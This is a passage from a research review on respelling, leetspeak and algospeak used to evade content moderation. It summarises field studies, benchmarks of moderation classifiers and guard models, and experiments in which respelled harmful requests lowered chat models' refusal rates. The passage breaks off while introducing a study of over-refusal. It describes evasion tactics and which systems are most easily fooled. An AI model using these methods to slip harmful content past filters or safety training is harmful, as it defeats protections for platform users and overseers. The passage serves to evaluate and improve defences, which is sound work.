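| aterial | AT640 | 1 | no | no |

The edit limit excludes "maturely", which has the same sound code as "material". Requiring the first two letters to match excludes "mitral", which is three edits away and would otherwise pass. The method still wrongly lists "materiel", a real word for military equipment, and misses "aterial" because the first letter is gone. It would also miss words with reordered syllables, a trick that *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) records for the Spanish word for "vaccine".

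Le and colleagues extracted more than 600,000 respellings from online writing. People hyphenate words, stretch them by repeating a letter, and capitalize part of a word to bring out another word inside it, as in "democRATs". Bhalerao and colleagues list ten types of alteration, but capitalization is not one of them.

### Spellings that only programs write

Le and colleagues also tested three programs that alter words to fool classifiers, checking how many of the programs' spellings people had ever written. TextBugger mostly imitates typos by swapping, deleting and replacing letters, VIPER adds accents, and DeepWordBug substitutes homoglyphs.

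For Reddit, which had more than 5 billion comments, the researchers altered five common offensive words and counted a spelling only if at least 50 people had used it. For online news, they altered more than 3,000 offensive words and counted any spelling that appeared in a set of 34 million comments.

| Program | Spellings found on Reddit | Spellings found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (about 11,000 of 152,000) |
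| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of about 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of about 19,000) |
| Anthro | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (about 16,000 of 29,000) |

Differences between the two tests could explain the gap between TextBugger's two figures, so the gap does not show that Reddit users misspell more like machines than news commenters do. The five Reddit words are among the most common swear words in English, so people have probably respelled them in more ways than most of the 3,000 words in the news test. The Reddit test also had about 150 times as many comments to search. News sites often moderate their comments, so moderators may have removed some of the missing spellings. Anthro's high scores are expected because it takes its spellings from similar comments.

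Even so, in the news figures, people had written only three or four of the roughly 50 spellings that TextBugger produced per word. A test that samples evenly from these machine-made typos mostly measures how a classifier handles spellings that nobody posts.

Testing a defense only on typos generated by a program can make it look more effective against human respellings than it is. Le and colleagues put a spelling corrector called NeuSpell in front of classifiers that already had protection against accents and homoglyphs. They measured how often TextBugger, which generates typos, and Anthro, which uses human respellings, could alter a harmful text that the classifier had caught so that it was no longer flagged. The corrector reduced TextBugger's average success rate from 81% to 66%, but Anthro's only from 81% to 74%.

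Machine-made typos are still a fair test of a classifier that screens posts from spammers who use software, since a program can post spellings that no person has ever used. Respellings from real comments are a better test of a classifier that mostly screens text typed by hand, and a later benchmark, NoisyHate, uses such respellings.

Le and colleagues showed crowd workers and professional annotators pairs of altered texts, one by Anthro and one by another program. Participants more often chose Anthro's text as the one written by a person and the one closer to the original meaning. Some said they recognized spellings from Reddit or YouTube comments, so familiarity may make some respellings easier to read than their letters alone would suggest.

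*CRYPTEXT* (Le, Yiran and colleagues, 2023) describes a searchable database that was built with the same method and adds new strings from Reddit and Twitter. It holds over 2 million tokens (here, whole strings as people typed them) grouped under more than 400,000 sounds, or about five per sound. There are fewer respellings than tokens, because the database includes correctly spelled words and stores versions with different capitals separately. A search allows up to three edits by default, so it will find more respellings than a one-edit search would, but also more unrelated words.

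The database also shows that posts with respelled words are more often negative. In November 2021, 67% of the tweets found by searching for "democrats" were negative. When Le and colleagues added respellings of the word to the search, the share rose to 87%. For "republicans" it rose from 66% to 84%, and for "vaccine" from 46% to 61%. A moderator or researcher who searches only for the standard spelling will therefore underestimate how negative the debate is. People who write "repubLIEcans" presumably want readers to notice the spelling, and may not be thinking about a filter.

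### Getting around the filter on Roblox

Readers of a collection of comments can't tell whether a filter prompted a respelling. Chat on Roblox, a gaming platform with many child users, provides better evidence because its filter replaces forbidden text with a row of # signs, so observers can see when the filter acts and what the user types next.

Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded the chat window in four popular games on public servers and used software to convert the video to text. They collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox's filter had masked at least part of 88,273 messages, or 4.3%.

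To study evasion, the researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users, choosing only from users with at least seven masked messages. They stopped when additional users no longer revealed new tactics. They found six:

- spreading a message over several lines, which was the most frequent
- rewording it, for example by writing digits as words
- altering the spelling, by sound or by adding or dropping letters and spaces
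- leetspeak
- abbreviations and code words
- trying one variant after another to see what the filter would allow

Only altered spelling and leetspeak are clearly ways of disguising words by changing their spelling. A filter that judged each line separately would miss the most frequent tactic, even if it recognized every respelling.

A small group of users sent most of the masked messages, although Kaushik and Hasan do not give a percentage. They recommend a slower, more capable model, perhaps with human moderators, for users the filter has already caught several times. That seems sensible, but they measured the concentration of masked messages, not of evasion. They looked for evasion only among users whose messages were heavily masked, so the study does not show how often other users respell words.

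The recordings also can't show how often respelling works. Roblox filters messages before they appear, so respellings that get through are readable, but those that fail appear only as # signs. Without a count of the failures, researchers can't calculate an evasion rate.

Turning video into text adds further uncertainty. In a check against two hours of hand-typed chat, the software recovered 92% of the messages, and its version of those was on average 97% similar to the original, so some apparent respellings will be the software's errors. To avoid counting the same message twice, the researchers also deleted messages that were more than 85% similar to another, which may have removed some second attempts that differed by only a letter or two. Also, many of the users are children, who misspell words by accident.

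### Algospeak

"Algospeak", from "algorithm" and "speak", is the language people use to get around moderation on TikTok and other social platforms. The best-known example is "unalive", meaning dead, to kill or to die by suicide. The linguist Adam Aleksic told the Illinois public radio station WILL that the word began in a 2013 Spider-Man meme and resurfaced in a Roblox meme in 2018. People discussing mental health on TikTok then adopted it to share their stories and resources.

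Algospeak mixes respellings with new vocabulary. "Seggs" for "sex" is a phonetic respelling, but "unalive" is a new word built from familiar parts. It looks and sounds nothing like "kill", so neither Anthro's method nor a spelling corrector could connect the two. The questionnaire in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) similarly lists changes of spelling and sound separately from new combinations such as "unalive", with questions about which kinds people have seen and which they have used.

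The distinction affects both detection and understanding. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, took 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered up to about half of the words in each, using seven kinds of algospeak. They asked language models to say whether each sentence contained misinformation and, separately, to reconstruct the altered words. These are some of the results for one model, GPT-4o-mini:

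| Kind of change | Altered words needed for half the sentences to escape detection | Altered words needed for reconstruction to fail half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Phonetic respellings | 5.2 (just beyond the range tested) | not reached |
| Misspellings that form no real word | not reached | not reached |

The code words escaped detection most easily but were also among the hardest changes to interpret. The model still flagged over 80% of the most heavily misspelled sentences. That is encouraging for platforms that can afford to run a language model on every post, though a small classifier may do much worse.

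The reconstruction results are weaker evidence about people because no people took part. The code words were also unfamiliar, whereas millions of TikTok users already know "unalive" and don't have to work out what it means. An established code word could therefore be as easy to read as ordinary English.

### Real filters and rumored ones

Anyone on Roblox can see the filter at work, but users of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube often have to guess whether a post has been filtered. A platform may remove a post, or it may do what users call shadowbanning, which is showing the post to fewer people without telling its author. If nobody watches a video, it could be because the platform shadowbanned it or because people weren't interested.

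Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist who studies what she calls "linguistic self-censorship", has reported that TikTok sometimes deletes or suppresses posts that mention suicide, race, gender or sex. She told the Illinois News Bureau that this affects already marginalized people most. YouTube says it has no list of banned words. Both claims could be true, since the platforms differ and a classifier can penalize a word in some contexts without a list.

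Rumors of suppression are enough to change how people write. When TikTok users began calling protests in Los Angeles "music festivals", the Daily Dot reported that they had trouble finding out whether the platform was suppressing the subject. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) observes that people act on their beliefs about algorithms, correct or not, and that their behavior then shapes the algorithms. In Poland, Kasprzak's *Algospeak, czyli jak uniknąć bana w social mediach* ("Algospeak, or how to avoid a ban on social media", 2026) argues that indiscriminate shadowbans push people to use more algospeak.

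The amount of respelling on a platform is therefore a poor measure of how strictly the platform filters. The amount also changes as filters begin to detect the respellings. Daniel Klug, who co-wrote an early study of algospeak, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok's filters soon detect simple leetspeak, and that people then switch to new codes, images or gestures.

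By 2026 some writers were objecting to the habit. Grierson (2026), in *Say what?*, an opinion piece in a Canadian student newspaper, called for people to phase out algospeak because it trivializes serious subjects, and added that the restrictions behind it "may not even be true". The blogger Anil Dash (2026) made a similar appeal in October in *We are going to kill “unalive”*. Dash blamed the platforms but acknowledged that in some cases nobody had tested whether the plain word would cause trouble. Dash had also heard people say "unalived" aloud when there was no algorithm to avoid.

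### Reasons other than abuse

People were respelling words online long before TikTok. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* traces leetspeak to the bulletin boards that preceded web forums, where people used it to avoid censorship or keep their messages out of keyword searches. It also became slang among young gamers, who might write "m4teri4l" as a joke or a sign of belonging rather than to evade a filter. Other respellings mock someone, such as "Leon Skum", an anagram of Elon Musk's name recorded in *Stronger Together* (2025).

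People also respell words to discuss illness, sex or their own identity where they expect a filter to misjudge them. Some are in distress. CrypText, for example, includes a post by someone who appears to be thinking about suicide and has replaced a letter in that word with a digit. A platform would want to recognize that spelling so it can offer help, not hide the post.

Where the state controls what people may publish, respelling can be a form of dissent. Chinese internet users have long written "river crab" in place of "harmony", an ironic term for censorship, because the two sound almost the same in Mandarin. This works like a phonetic respelling, but it replaces whole characters instead of letters. Software that detects respelled abuse could detect this kind of dissent equally well.

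Field data rarely shows which of these reasons applies, so researchers must infer the writer's intent from the surrounding text. The choice of sources can also bias the answer. Anthro and CrypText draw mostly on text collected to study abuse, which will contain more abusive respellings than ordinary conversation does. CrypText suggests that a classifier could treat a respelling itself as a warning sign. Using it this way on a forum for cancer patients or gay teenagers could flag many of the people the classifier is supposed to protect.

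Well-meant respellings can also do harm. Some people set up their own filters to avoid reading about assault or suicide. Dash points out that these filters stop working when other people misspell the words or replace them with emoji.

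## Controlled tests of moderation classifiers

Field records show which respellings people use, but rarely how many get past a filter. To measure that, researchers alter the spelling themselves. Most tests follow the same four steps:

1. Take a set of texts that people have already labeled harmful or acceptable.
2. Copy each text and alter the copy at a known rate, such as 10% of its characters or one word per sentence.
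3. Give the copy the same label as the original, on the assumption that its meaning has not changed.
4. Run the classifier on both versions and compare the results.

Two common measures of the difference are the fall in the detection rate and the share of originally correct decisions that the classifier loses. In the hypothetical test described earlier, the classifier caught 90 of 100 harmful texts as written and 50 after respelling, so its detection rate fell by 40 percentage points. But it could have missed 45 texts that it had caught before and caught 5 that it had missed, which would mean it lost half of its 90 correct decisions. The share lost is never smaller than the fall in the rate, so figures of the two kinds are not comparable.

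### Early tests

In 2017, the year Perspective launched, Hossein Hosseini and colleagues found that tiny misspellings could sharply lower its toxicity scores. Doubling one letter of an insult lowered a comment's score from 0.84 to 0.20, and putting a full stop inside another insult lowered a score from 0.80 to 0.13. For *NoisyHate* (2023), Ye, Le and Lee ran the same altered comments through Perspective in 2022 and got 0.88 and 0.86. The scores of two altered comments from 2019 papers had also risen, from 0.07 to 0.55 and from 0.27 to 0.74. Jigsaw had evidently improved the service, but developers can easily fix published examples, so these four are weak evidence of how well it handles unpublished respellings.

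Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, tested Perspective and four other systems on offensive tweets. Perspective caught 68% of the tweets as written. Adding a space after every character lowered that by 2 points, but removing all the spaces lowered it by 34. One classifier caught nothing once the spaces were removed. Another, which split run-together text into words before classifying it, caught 6 points more than it had with the spaces in place. That gain is not clear evidence of success, because the figures cover only offensive tweets, and a classifier that treats any strange-looking text as offensive would also do well on them.

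It is also doubtful that text without spaces is easy to read, since the French readers in Mirault and colleagues' experiment took 71% longer to read it. Rusert and colleagues did ask people to rate the readability of 50 altered tweets, but those were altered using their own method, which replaces whole words.

### NoisyHate

NoisyHate (Ye et al., final version 2025) uses respellings that people have actually written. Ye and colleagues started with about two million toxicity-labeled public comments released by Jigsaw and discarded any that contained nonstandard English words. They then trained a BERT model to recognize toxicity and removed each comment's words one at a time to find which most affected the model's score.

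The researchers respelled only that word, using Anthro, which finds real respellings by their sound. By default, Anthro mostly returns words with repeated letters, so they made rarer kinds of respelling more likely to be selected. This produced 2,120 altered sentences.

Five crowd workers then saw each altered sentence next to the original. They clicked on the respelled word and rated, from 1 to 5, how well it could replace the original word. The researchers dropped 413 sentences because workers had failed to find the altered word. Of the remaining 1,707, they kept the 1,339 that workers judged to be good substitutes. Workers rejected more than 30% of the sentences with dropped letters or symbols, but only 11% of those in which capitals bring out a second word, as in "democRATs".

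This is a better check than most benchmarks have, but it doesn't test whether people can read the respellings. The workers were shown the answer, so they could judge whether a respelling was plausible without having to work it out. The sentences are also partly artificial, because a program chose where to insert respellings that people had once typed.

The first test was whether spelling correctors could restore the original word:

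| Corrector | Repeated letters | Dropped letters | Symbols | Mixed capitals | Capitals that form a word | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search suggestions | 70% | 75% | 32% | 93% | 95% | 76% |
| pyspellchecker | 54% | 48% | 81% | 95% | 95% | 73% |
| Bing Spell Check | 41% | 53% | 43% | 94% | 96% | 63% |
| NeuSpell | 29% | 55% | 45% | 87% | 93% | 58% |

The overall figures overstate how well the correctors work. The researchers ignored capitalization when marking the answers, so a corrector could score well in two of the five categories by leaving the word unchanged. Ye and colleagues suggest that pyspellchecker, a simple program that checks one word at a time, did well because it always offers a guess. In ordinary comments, always guessing would also turn names and slang into other words, but the researchers had already removed comments containing such words.

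The second test was of toxicity classifiers, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Classifier | Caught as written | Caught after respelling |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 81.4% | 67.2% |
| BERT | between 81.4% and 91.5% | 55.7% |
| RoBERTa, trained on offensive tweets | 91.5% | 55.7% at most |

Some of these figures are ranges because the paper gives exact scores only for the best and worst models on the original sentences and the top two on the altered ones. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, did best on ordinary spelling, but respelling one word per sentence raised its evasion rate from 8.5% to at least 44%. Perspective did worst on ordinary spelling, with an evasion rate of 19%, and best on respelled text, with 33%.

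Every sentence in NoisyHate is toxic, so the test cannot measure false positives. Perspective's lead on altered text could partly reflect a greater tendency to flag odd spellings. In 2022, Jigsaw introduced a version of Perspective that processes text as bytes, but Ye and colleagues do not state which version they tested.

### Polish, Chinese, Korean and Arabic

Other scripts allow substitutions that English does not. In Polish, for example, people often type accented letters such as "ę" without the accent. In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) built a Polish test of 900 questions and chatbot answers, 200 of them safe and 50 in each of 14 categories of harm. They also made an altered copy with missing or changed accents, keyboard typos, errors typical of scanning software, and letters added, dropped, swapped or replaced. A program chose between 1 and 20 changes at random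 for each text.

The scores below are macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for safe and unsafe text. Calling everything unsafe would score 0.438.

| Model | Original | Altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on PL-Guard's data | 0.927 | 0.913 | 0.014 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4o-mini, given definitions of the harms | 0.859 | 0.803 | 0.056 |
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.840 | 0.753 | 0.087 |
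| Llama Guard 3, trained on PL-Guard and two other sets | 0.938 | 0.814 | 0.124 |
| GPT-4.1, given definitions of the harms | 0.827 | 0.506 | 0.321 |

The score of HerBERT, a small Polish relative of BERT, fell the least. Krasnodębska and colleagues take this as evidence for small, specialized models, but HerBERT had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection as the test. On a Polish translation of another safety test, without added misspellings, the same HerBERT model scored 0.678, while Llama Guard 3 as released scored 0.784. GPT-4.1's macro F1 could have fallen because it missed more harmful text or because it flagged more safe text, and the figures don't show which.

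A writer can disguise a Chinese character by splitting it into its parts. For example, 加 ("add") consists of 力 and 口, and a reader will probably still recognize it when these are written as two separate characters. A writer can also replace the parts with the Japanese characters カ and ロ, which look almost the same. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both changes on 12 recent general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each of 980 texts, they marked the words that mattered most to the label, then altered those words, the rest of the text, or both.

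| What they altered | Fall in accuracy (points) | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| The surrounding text | 2.1 | 81.6% |
| The key words | 4.4 | 77.3% |
| Both | 8.5 | 68.3% |

With the changes, the share of harmful texts missed rose by 6.1 points overall, and the share of harmless or unclear texts flagged rose by 4.7. Warning the models about disguised characters helped by only one or two points. Showing them a picture of the text helped with the Japanese substitutes but made Chinese characters split into parts harder for them to handle.

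The models lost 24% of their correct decisions, but that figure exaggerates the harm because overall accuracy fell by only 5 points. On a subset of the original texts, the models agreed with the reference labels only about 65% of the time. If that rate held for all the original texts, the lost decisions alone would have lowered accuracy by about 16 points, so wrong decisions that became right must have offset about 11 of them. Many of the changes in both directions are probably inconsistent decisions on borderline texts.

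Writers can also disguise Chinese text by swapping in characters that sound the same or nearly the same, or digits that stand for syllables, as in "88" for "bye-bye". Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, collected 500 real posts with such substitutions from RedNote, a Chinese social platform. Half are offensive and the rest are jokes or typos, so the test also measures how often classifiers wrongly flag harmless respelled text.

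| Model | Offensive posts caught | Inoffensive posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59% | 15% |
| o3-mini | 54% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 2% |

Replacing one Chinese character with another was the hardest disguise to detect, perhaps because the result can be an ordinary sentence. One insult in the collection reads literally as "This building is sheltered from the wind." Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its detection rate to 37%, because it reasoned about the literal meaning. Giving it a transcription of the sounds raised the rate to 50%. These rates on real posts are low, but nobody rewrote the posts in standard spelling for comparison, so the study can't show how much of the failure the respelling caused.

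Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, so a writer can change one consonant or vowel and keep roughly the same sound. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) took the rules in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* from real reviews on travel and map sites. They altered 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences, combining two to four kinds of change each time. The changes included respelling by sound, substituting lookalikes, using foreign scripts, reordering syllables and inserting symbols.

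A multilingual toxicity classifier scored an F1 of 79 on the original sentences and 57 on the altered ones. Further training on ordinary Korean sentences raised the first score to 95 but lowered the second to 54. After the same training, two other classifiers scored 92 and 77 on the original sentences and 70 and 66 on the altered ones. Because the researchers altered the neutral sentences too, a classifier could not do well just by treating strange spelling as toxic.

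Evidence for Arabic is thinner. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing letters with similar-sounding ones lowered the accuracy of one model, CAMeLBERT, by 31%. The paper tested general-purpose Arabic models, so the figure is at best weak evidence about moderation classifiers.

### Thirteen moderation systems

The broadest recent comparison in English is *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* by Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026). They tested 13 moderation systems on 249 harmful sentences of at most ten words, edited by three programs that make ordinary character changes. With TextBugger, one of the three programs, evasion rates ranged from 5.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 62.3% for the smaller version of ShieldGemma, Google's family of guard models.

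Yang and colleagues define evasion as whatever the system fails to detect, and most of these rates correspond to a whole number of sentences out of 249. Both facts suggest that the rates include sentences the systems had already missed in their original spelling, so they may not measure the effect of the edits alone.

The paper reports how often ten of the systems caught the original sentences, but only by category of harm. Its percentages imply that 138 of the 249 sentences count as insults. The larger ShieldGemma caught 45% of the insults, so it must have missed at least 76 sentences, or 30.5% of all 249, before anyone altered them. The same calculation gives a minimum for each of the ten:

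| System | Missed after TextBugger's edits | Missed as written (minimum) | Net increase (maximum, in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.2% | 4.4% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 6.0% | 1.6 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 16.9% | 12.0% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.9% | 13.7% | 5.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 18.9% | 12.4% | 6.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.9% | 14.1% | 7.8 |
| Enkrypt AI | 24.9% | 19.3% | 5.6 |
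| Perspective | 32.5% | 21.3% | 11.2 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 32.9% | 21.7% | 11.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 37.8% | 30.5% | 7.3 |

For every system in the table, most of the misses probably had nothing to do with spelling. The true increases may be even smaller, since the systems also missed sentences in other categories. Results from the other two programs also suggest that spelling was not the main cause. Each system's evasion rates under the three programs were within about four points of one another, as expected if largely the same sentences got through each time. The remaining three systems, including the small ShieldGemma (62.3%), have no published scores on the original sentences, so the effect of the edits on them cannot be determined.

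The comparison measures how often classifiers miss harmful text, but not how often they flag harmless text that has been respelled. Yang and colleagues also found that disguises that change more than the spelling could reduce detection to below 1%, while people still recognized the harmful content more than 86% of the time. A classifier that handles typos may therefore still miss other disguised text that people can read.

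### Older classifiers and large models

The English comparison does not clearly show that large language models handle respelling better than older classifiers, although they have seen far more misspelled text. Its five general-purpose models missed between 5% and 19% of the edited sentences, while the eight dedicated moderation systems missed between 17% and 62%. But the general-purpose models also missed fewer of the original sentences, so their lead may not come from handling respelling better. The dedicated systems include guards built on large language models, such as Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, and these did worse than Amazon Comprehend.

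The Polish results show the opposite pattern, with GPT-4.1's performance falling more than 20 times as much as HerBERT's. In Chinese, models released in 2026 still made more errors when characters were altered. Together, these studies do not support a general trend by model age or size. Establishing one would require running the same original and altered texts through successive models, with each set to the same false positive rate.

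Across these tests, better performance on ordinary spelling did not reliably bring better performance on altered spelling. RoBERTa scored highest of the three classifiers on NoisyHate's original sentences but lowest on the respelled ones. Training on ordinary Korean raised the multilingual classifier's score on ordinary Korean but slightly lowered its score on altered text. When Krasnodębska and colleagues added more than 140,000 examples, most of them machine-translated, to HerBERT's training set, its score rose from 0.927 to 0.935 on the original Polish texts and fell from 0.913 to 0.879 on the altered ones. A platform that chooses a classifier by its accuracy on ordinary spelling could easily choose one that handles respelling worse.

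### Labels, readability and realistic rates

All of these results depend on the assumption that the original's label still fits the altered text, which is sometimes false. Writing "democRATs" in place of "democrats" adds an insult, so it could make a neutral comment toxic. NoisyHate avoids this problem by starting with comments that are already toxic, but a test of false positives could not, because it has to start with non-toxic ones.

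Labels can also be unreliable before anyone alters the text. When two people independently labeled the 980 texts in SinoGlyphBench, their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then settled the disagreements, but a model that classifies a disputed text differently after it is altered has not necessarily made a mistake.

Few of the tests establish that people can read the altered versions. Wang and colleagues did better than most by showing 572 altered characters, without the surrounding sentences, to two people, who identified 99% correctly. This shows that people can recognize the characters, but not how quickly they can read a sentence full of them. Nobody checked whether people could read PL-Guard's altered text. Twenty random changes would barely affect a long answer but could make a short question unreadable, so some of the "misses" may be text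 that a person couldn't read either.

A test in which every harmful text contains a respelling can't show how much harmful text a platform misses overall, because that also depends on how often people respell. In NoisyHate, respelling raised Perspective's evasion rate by 14 points. If only 5% of the harmful comments on a site contained such respellings, the site's overall evasion rate would rise by 0.7 points. The 5% is invented, because the field studies do not provide a reliable figure. Abusers who know about a filter would presumably respell far more often.

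Benchmarks that test only one altered version of each text understate what a persistent person can achieve. Some Roblox users tried one variant after another until something got past the filter. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of success, about 70% of people would succeed within three attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure is only illustrative.

Fixed tests can also become too easy, because developers can train on them once they are published. A high score may then mean only that the classifier has learned the particular spellings in the test.

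### Closed services and the end of Perspective

Outsiders can't tell whether that has happened with a closed service. They can send it text and record the scores, but they can't inspect the training data, so they don't know whether the classifier fails on a respelling because it was missing from that data or for some other reason. They also can't tell whether the service corrects spelling before classifying the text. Hartmann and colleagues mention that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text and that its documentation did not say so. Inserting characters into a longer comment could therefore change which words it scored.

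Silent updates can change rankings as well as scores. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which rescoring the responses of 37 language models with a later version of Perspective changed the models' toxicity ranking. The score for Hosseini's altered comment rose from 0.20 to 0.88, which shows that the service changed between 2017 and 2022, but not what changed or exactly when.

Despite this, Perspective became the standard measure because it was free, fast and easy to use. It grew out of a collaboration between Jigsaw and Wikimedia, and publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. In 83 of them it was a baseline for comparing other systems, and in most of the rest it was the measuring instrument. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone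 tool, and is offering no help with moving to another service.

Once Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, researchers will have only saved scores. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, which researchers can use to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. But a respelling test also needs a score for the altered text, and the archive has one only if that exact version was already in one of the datasets. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models, which would let researchers score new respellings.

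Tests that replace Perspective with another closed service would still be hard to repeat. Yang and colleagues tested 13 systems, including OpenAI's free moderation service, "omni-moderation-latest". OpenAI can change the model behind that name, so a researcher who repeats the test next year and gets a different evasion rate may be measuring a different model. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma did not do especially well in the comparison, but anyone can keep a copy of them and run the same test again.

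## Experiments on chat models: refusals and internal probes

A moderation classifier only has to label text, while a chat model has to understand a request and decide whether to answer it. Altered spelling can affect the chat model's understanding and its decision to different degrees. In the worst case, the model understands a misspelled harmful request well enough to answer it but does not refuse.

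*Jailbroken* (2023) offers an explanation called mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses a huge and varied collection of text, including plenty of typos, slang and leetspeak. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer examples, most of them probably spelled normally. A model may therefore be able to interpret a misspelled harmful request without having learned to refuse it. The original evidence came from Base64, an encoding that people can't read. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could follow instructions written in Base64, but their safety training probably contained no such requests.

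If the same is true of readable misspellings, models should recover the meaning of a respelled request, fail to refuse it, and give a harmful answer. Researchers have tested each prediction, mostly on small models.

### How models recover a misspelled word

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called the token's hidden state. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) used hidden states to measure how well three Llama models recover scrambled words. The models have 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training).

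The researchers chose words of at least ten letters that the tokenizer keeps whole, and scrambled some or all of the inner letters. For example, "relationship" became "relatinioshp", which the tokenizer splits into fragments. At each layer, they compared the hidden state of the original word with that of the scrambled word's last fragment. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means no similarity.

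The two hidden states were unrelated in the lowest layers but grew more alike from layer to layer. Their similarity score ended close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled. When all the inner letters were scrambled, the score reached only about 0.5, and in the largest model it fell again in the last layers.

Wei and colleagues also replaced some or all of the other words in the passage with underscores. This made almost no difference, even when the target word was fully scrambled. They conclude that the models rely on the form of the word and, unlike people, do not turn to context when the form is unclear. They based the comparison with people on earlier research and did not test any people themselves.

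The difference between models and people may be smaller than that. Llama models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at a scrambled word can't reflect later text, while a person can read on and then look back. The models may also use context at later tokens, which the score ignores. Long words are easy to identify from their letters alone, so context couldn't help much. When the letters fit more than one word, as with "from" and "form", a language model can use context well, as BERT did in Sperduti and Moreo's test.

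A lightly scrambled word therefore ends up with nearly the same representation as the original. If a model fails to refuse a request containing a few such words, it is probably not because the model can't read them. Wei and colleagues tested only scrambled English words, so leetspeak and phonetic respellings could give different results.

### Able to read the request, but not refusing it

Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested refusals and understanding separately in ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The test used 200 harmful requests in English, Arabic and Hindi, each in normal spelling and in an altered form. The English requests became leetspeak. The Arabic ones became Arabizi, the mix of Latin letters and digits in which many people type Arabic online, and the Hindi ones became ITRANS, a standard way of writing Hindi in Latin letters. Another model then sorted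 the responses:

| Requests | Refused | On topic | Off topic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| English in leetspeak | 47.8% | 0.4% | 51.8% | 0.0% |
| Arabic | 93.2% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Arabic in Arabizi | 25.4% | 5.0% | 64.2% | 5.5% |
| Hindi | 92.5% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Hindi in ITRANS | 31.8% | 8.7% | 57.5% | 2.1% |

Leetspeak halved the refusal rate, but the models wrote about something else instead of answering the requests. Only 116 of the 12,000 responses, about 1%, contained specific harmful content. Counting every response without a refusal as a successful attack would have greatly overstated how dangerous leetspeak was.

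The average refusal rates hide large differences between models. Two Qwen3 models refused only 16% of the leetspeak requests, while Gemma-2-9B refused 89%. Model size does not explain the differences, since Llama-3.2-3B refused 88% and the much larger Gemma-3-27B refused 78%.

To test whether the models could read the requests, Bin Safi showed them an altered request and four similar requests in normal spelling, and checked which of the four they rated the most probable match. The models wrote no response, so refusals could not affect the result. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In six of the 18 combinations of model and script, the model failed a check that it could handle the question format. In the other 12, the models identified the request 22 to 80.5 percentage points more often than they had refused or answered it. They refused only 18% of the requests they could identify, compared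 with 8% of those they could not.

Picking the right request out of four is easier than working it out without choices. A model might match "m4teri4l" to "material" by the unchanged letters without understanding the request. Bin Safi controlled for this in the Arabizi and ITRANS tests by offering the choices in English, and the models still identified 47% to 76% of the requests. The leetspeak test had no such control.

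Bin Safi also asked five models to rewrite each request in normal spelling, then gave each model its own version to answer. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. Gemma-3-4B, for example, refused 34% of the ITRANS requests before rewriting and 86% after. Refusals usually rose more when the model rewrote the requests more accurately. They did not rise for two models on leetspeak. Gemma-2-9B was already refusing 88% of those requests, and Llama-3.2-3B rewrote them badly.

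Warning a model about disguised text sometimes helps too. A warning made little difference in the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, but when they told Intern models to expect disguised Chinese characters, the share of correct moderation decisions that stayed correct after the text was disguised rose from 67% to 78% for split characters and from 55% to 63% for Japanese lookalikes.

These results support only part of the hypothesis. The models could often recover the meaning of a disguised request, but that meaning did not lead them to refuse, and they rarely acted on it in any other way. A more capable model would probably decode leetspeak without being asked, and could then give a harmful answer if it did not refuse. Results from the largest model, Gemma-3-27B, hint at this. It responded on topic to 14% of the Arabizi requests and gave specific harmful content for 4%, the highest rates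 of the ten models for that script.

### Refusing harmless requests too

Altered spelling can also make a model refuse too much. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent four small models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, first in plain text and then in homoglyphs:

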